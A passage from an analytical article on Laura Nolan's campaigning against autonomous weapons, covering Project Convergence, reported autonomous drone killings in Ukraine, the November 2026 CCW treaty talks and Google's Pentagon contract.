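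Nolan gave a partial answer in a 2022 interview with Mozilla's Internet Health Report. She accepted that treaties are not static laws that everyone obeys, and put some of her hope in moral norms, citing the strong norm against using nuclear weapons even among countries that have them. That example overstates the power of norms, because nuclear powers also hold back for fear of retaliation in kind. A government that secretly lets its drones choose targets would have much less to fear.

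### Her later role as a spokesperson

Stuart Heritage, a Guardian columnist, called Nolan "a modern hero". Scholars appear to have taken less notice of the interview, perhaps because it contained no new data and others had already written about flash wars at length. They were interested in the movement she belonged to. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treated the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots as an early focus for organising among technology workers, and identified mass open letters as one of its main tactics.

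Nolan continued to speak for the campaign, and other activists came to rely on her as a source. Angwin asked O'Sullivan what the UN talks had achieved by September 2021. O'Sullivan replied that a growing group of countries supported new international rules, citing Nolan, who had represented technology workers at the talks that year. O'Sullivan also wanted a ban to exclude rocket defences, for much the same reasons as Altmann and Sauer.

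In July 2022 Mozilla's podcast IRL opened its episode *The Tech We Won't Build* with the story of Nolan's resignation. Another guest, Yves Moreau, was asking journals to retract papers that used facial recognition and DNA profiling on minority groups, the kind of research that had troubled Nolan in 2019. By 2022 Nolan was connecting weapons with more ordinary software, telling the Internet Health Report that if people cannot agree that it is wrong to automate decisions about killing, there is little hope for decisions about jobs or welfare benefits. This doesn't quite follow, since governments could keep their weapons and still regulate hiring software, which they have fewer military reasons to protect. She also said developers often work on one part of a system without knowing what the whole is for, and encouraged them to ask.

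The Big Tech Show's *Killer robots and the Irish Google worker who quit because of it* introduced Nolan as a "lethal autonomous weapons expert". She had earned that description through years of campaigning and study, although her first-hand experience was with civilian computer systems. Fortune was still asking her about Google and the military in May 2026.

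## Autonomous attacks, treaty talks and Google's military work, 2020–2026

In a three-week exercise in 2020 called Project Convergence, the US Army tested an AI-enabled "kill web", a network that connects target-finding software to weapons. The Army boasted that the network could detect a target and fire on it within 20 seconds. Nolan described the network that year in an essay for the campaign, *AI Enabled Kill Webs and the Slippery Slope towards Autonomous Weapons Systems*. It combined drone footage with other information and marked threats on a digital map, and soldiers could fire a drone's missiles from a smartphone app.

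A person still approved each strike, so Nolan accepted that this might not count as an autonomous weapon. But she doubted that anyone could make a sound decision so quickly. She suspected that soldiers would simply press an "I-believe button", leaving the real decision to the software.

The soldier has less than the full 20 seconds, because that time includes what the machines need to pass on the data and aim. If the machines took 12 seconds, the soldier would have eight. That may be long enough to check that a symbol on the map is where the enemy ought to be, but not to call another unit or watch what a man with a rifle does next.

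Nolan also thought that a system built for speed might not reward vigilance. Suppose the software is right 95 times in 100. An officer who approves everything will also be right 95 times in 100 and will work faster than a colleague who checks, so an army that judges its officers by speed will prefer the one who doesn't check.

How well a person can judge a target depends on the information available as well as the time. The American officer who diverted a missile from a Serbian church in 1999 had only about three seconds, but he could see a live picture. A soldier learns much less from a symbol on a phone. Nolan complained that the public reporting on Project Convergence never discussed how the Army designed its screens or what it taught soldiers about the software's weaknesses. That seems a stronger criticism than the one about the 20 seconds.

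She also found a problem with testing. The Army was pleased that it could get a new pod working on a drone without "time-consuming safety recertifications". This is normal in an experiment, but it fits poorly with a principle from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group, that AI systems should be tested throughout their lives within a well-defined use.

### The test near Bakhmut

About four years later, a Ukrainian company apparently removed the person altogether in a test. New Scientist reported the test on 10 June 2026, in an article listed by the Oxford Internet Institute as *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy.

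According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), the company sent ten quadcopters to the front in "Terminator Mode", in which they searched an area and attacked whatever they found. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. The test took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut.

The drones sent back no video, so nobody watched the attack. Niles reports in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that the company later checked the area with drones flown by human pilots, which showed a wrecked truck and the bodies of two soldiers. It is reasonable to infer that the autonomous drones killed the soldiers, but the area was heavily contested, and artillery or another unit's drones could have killed them. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones, so he has a reason to advertise what they can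 do. Ukrainian military officials did not answer the magazine's questions about the test.

The headline in Tom's Hardware treated the killings as fact, whereas ntv's more careful *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) used "soll", which in German can mark a claim as someone else's. The drones may not have been the first to kill in this way. One reader of Tom's Hardware recalled reports that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had done so in Libya in 2020.

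Ukraine officially bans AI from making the final decision to attack people. If the ban already applied in 2024, the test violated it. Officials at the press event said that people have the final say, but that the government was discussing with companies whether to relax the rules. Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the test.

If his account is true, the drones did what their makers wanted, so this was not the kind of accident Nolan described to the Guardian. But a weapon that attacks everything in an area will also attack medics and soldiers who are trying to surrender, even when it works as designed. Gerald Mako pointed out in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that such weapons may also leave no video or operator's log. If the drones had killed a farmer and nobody had found his body, even the company would not have known.

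### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 3 July 2026, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that Russia was using an AI-controlled version of its Molniya attack drone in the city. Three days later, one of these drones exploded near a gas station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

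Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports the findings of a New York Times investigation into the attack. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found cameras in the wreckage of Molniya drones but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They also found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and is often used in robots. Its data was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and code showing what kinds of objects it would attack.

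From this they worked out how the attack probably happened. Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. As it approached, its software chose the final target, probably the station's propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise from images. The drone did not reach the tanks. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reported that it hit a wall and exploded, scattering shrapnel. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it had failed to get round a building near the station.

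The missing antenna means that nobody was steering the drone at the end of its flight, but it could have been flying to a fixed point that someone chose before launch. The computer shows that the drone could have recognised objects. Only the code shows that it was supposed to choose among them, and the account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with Russia.

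Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones from the attack that had stayed largely intact, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. But the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. That drone probably carried the same system as the others in its group, though the published evidence does not quite prove it.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. In *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, Ruberry (2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Neither description rules out an earlier case elsewhere.

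### Machine error and human choice

At least one software error occurred in Zaporizhzhia, when the drone flew into a building. But someone in the Russian forces made the more important decision, which was to send an explosive drone to a gas station in a city. If the software had worked perfectly, the drone would have hit the propane tanks, and the explosion could easily have killed more people than the crash did.

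A remotely piloted drone could have done the same harm. Its pilot might have avoided the wall or noticed the people nearby, but a pilot willing to blow up a gas station might not have turned back to spare them. The strike is therefore closer to Nolan's comments to Inverse about people using these weapons on purpose than to her example of a machine mistaking a hunter for a soldier.

Recent tests support Nolan's claim that armies can only properly test autonomous weapons in combat, though they don't prove it. According to Ukraine, Russia had been testing its AI drones among civilians in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Kokhanovskyy's company ran its test on the front line, and Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that Ukraine was trying out systems that select their own targets in Crimea. However, a firing range with a few walls on it might have exposed the fault in the Russian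 drone.

The Nvidia computer is instead evidence for the Slashdot reader's doubt that a ban could work when the parts are so easy to buy. Nvidia told the Times that it does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia but cannot track every unit that passes through resellers. Export controls evidently did not keep the computer out of Russian drones. A treaty could still forbid armies from using it this way, but the treaty would have to work without controlling the parts.

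Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argued that existing law also makes it hard to assign blame for the two attacks, because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. In Zaporizhzhia, he wrote, the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This is true of the propane tanks, but by Meduza's account people had chosen the particular gas station, and a court could ask why they attacked it without knowing which tank the software selected. The makers of the Bakhmut drones were just as clear about their intentions. His argument is strongest where a commander sends a weapon after soldiers and it unexpectedly kills someone else, because then nobody intended the death. Nolan warned about that kind of accident, and neither attack was a clear case of it.

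### The treaty talks of November 2026

CCW members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. On the opening day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the two countries looked set to resist binding rules. Russia blocked the agenda that day.

A clear majority of states at the conference backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In August 2019 the campaign's count was 29, but that was for states in favour of a ban, whereas a binding instrument could merely restrict the weapons.

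But the CCW decides by consensus, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its operative parts in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", although nobody seemed to know what that was. During the night this became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday, states were considering whether to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding what it would contain or whether it would be legally binding.

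Løvold strongly favours a treaty and regards this as a defeat. He is right about the missing legal status, but the verb matters less than the fight over it suggests. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a proposal that Russia itself sponsored, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. But that committee's mandate named a convention as the goal, and the committee could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote, whereas the CCW's new mandate names only an "instrument", which any state can block.

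The objectors gave few reasons that dealt with the weapons themselves. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind, which does not explain why Moscow was opposed. Mako reported that some states made a more substantial argument, that existing humanitarian law is enough. The conference drafts moved in that direction as the United States and Russia worked on the text. One draft would have had the new instrument mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". Mako's own explanation is that the United States, Russia and China want to keep their freedom of action and their military advantage.

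The argument that existing law is enough has some force in the Zaporizhzhia case. Deliberately attacking a civilian site is already illegal, and a new treaty would not have made the Russian operators more likely to obey. The argument is weaker for the accidents Nolan described, because the law requires commanders to take precautions but does not specify how much testing is enough or how long a person needs to approve a strike. Mako wanted the United States to push for international standards on testing and accountability instead of a total ban, which he feared adversaries would ignore. Such standards would address a good part of Nolan's engineering argument if states let others see the results.

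Even a binding text might not cover the hardest cases. Castellanos-Jankiewicz complained that the experts' report prepared for the conference covered human control before and during the use of a weapon, but did not deal adequately with drones that nobody can observe. Once jamming cuts the radio link, people have no control beyond what they decided before launch. He also objected that the report assigned no responsibility to the companies that build the systems.

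### Google and the Pentagon

On 4 February 2025 Google published new AI principles that dropped the pledges on weapons and surveillance it had made after the staff protest of 2018. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), an AFP report, quoted the justification given by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" amid a global competition, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". This is a reason to work with democratic governments, but it does not explain why Google could not do so and still refuse to build weapons, as it had said in 2018 that it would.

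The weapons pledge had been firmer than the surveillance clause that made Nolan resign. Its removal made it easier for Google to agree, in spring 2026, to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan's troubles at Google had begun eight years earlier with a plan to build data centres for classified work.

Fortune's Beatrice Nolan reported the terms in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). The agreement states that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Legal experts told her that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI added that Google has to remove any safety filter that stops the government from doing something lawful.

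The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Mako thought this wording left room for doubt about when people can be taken out of the loop. An army could argue that a soldier who approves a target on a phone in a few seconds meets the standard. Laura Nolan had objected to that situation in 2020.

The contract does not put Gemini inside a drone. A Google DeepMind researcher, speaking anonymously, said such models are still too large and slow for that. They are better suited to the kind of work Maven did. He worried that contracts like this one would set the terms for more capable systems later.

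Google told staff in the memo that it worked "proudly" with the military and would continue to do so. It did not answer Fortune's request for comment. Beatrice Nolan suggested that Google could also point out that its competitors OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, and that refusing carried risks. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

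Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the number later reached about 1,000. About 4,000 had signed the Maven letter. Laura Nolan told Fortune that staff had lost leverage partly because of layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry. She said companies wanted to move money into AI and thought it "may even be able to replace engineers". She added that technology workers had never been well organised because employers had usually treated them well.

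She also thought Google had learned from Maven. She said the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, so "it is harder to organize internally now". Nolan left in 2018 and did not see most of this herself, but it fits what the DeepMind researcher described. He said many colleagues had not heard of the contract because Google never clearly told them about it. He hoped staff could use the little leverage they had left to get Google to commit to more transparency.
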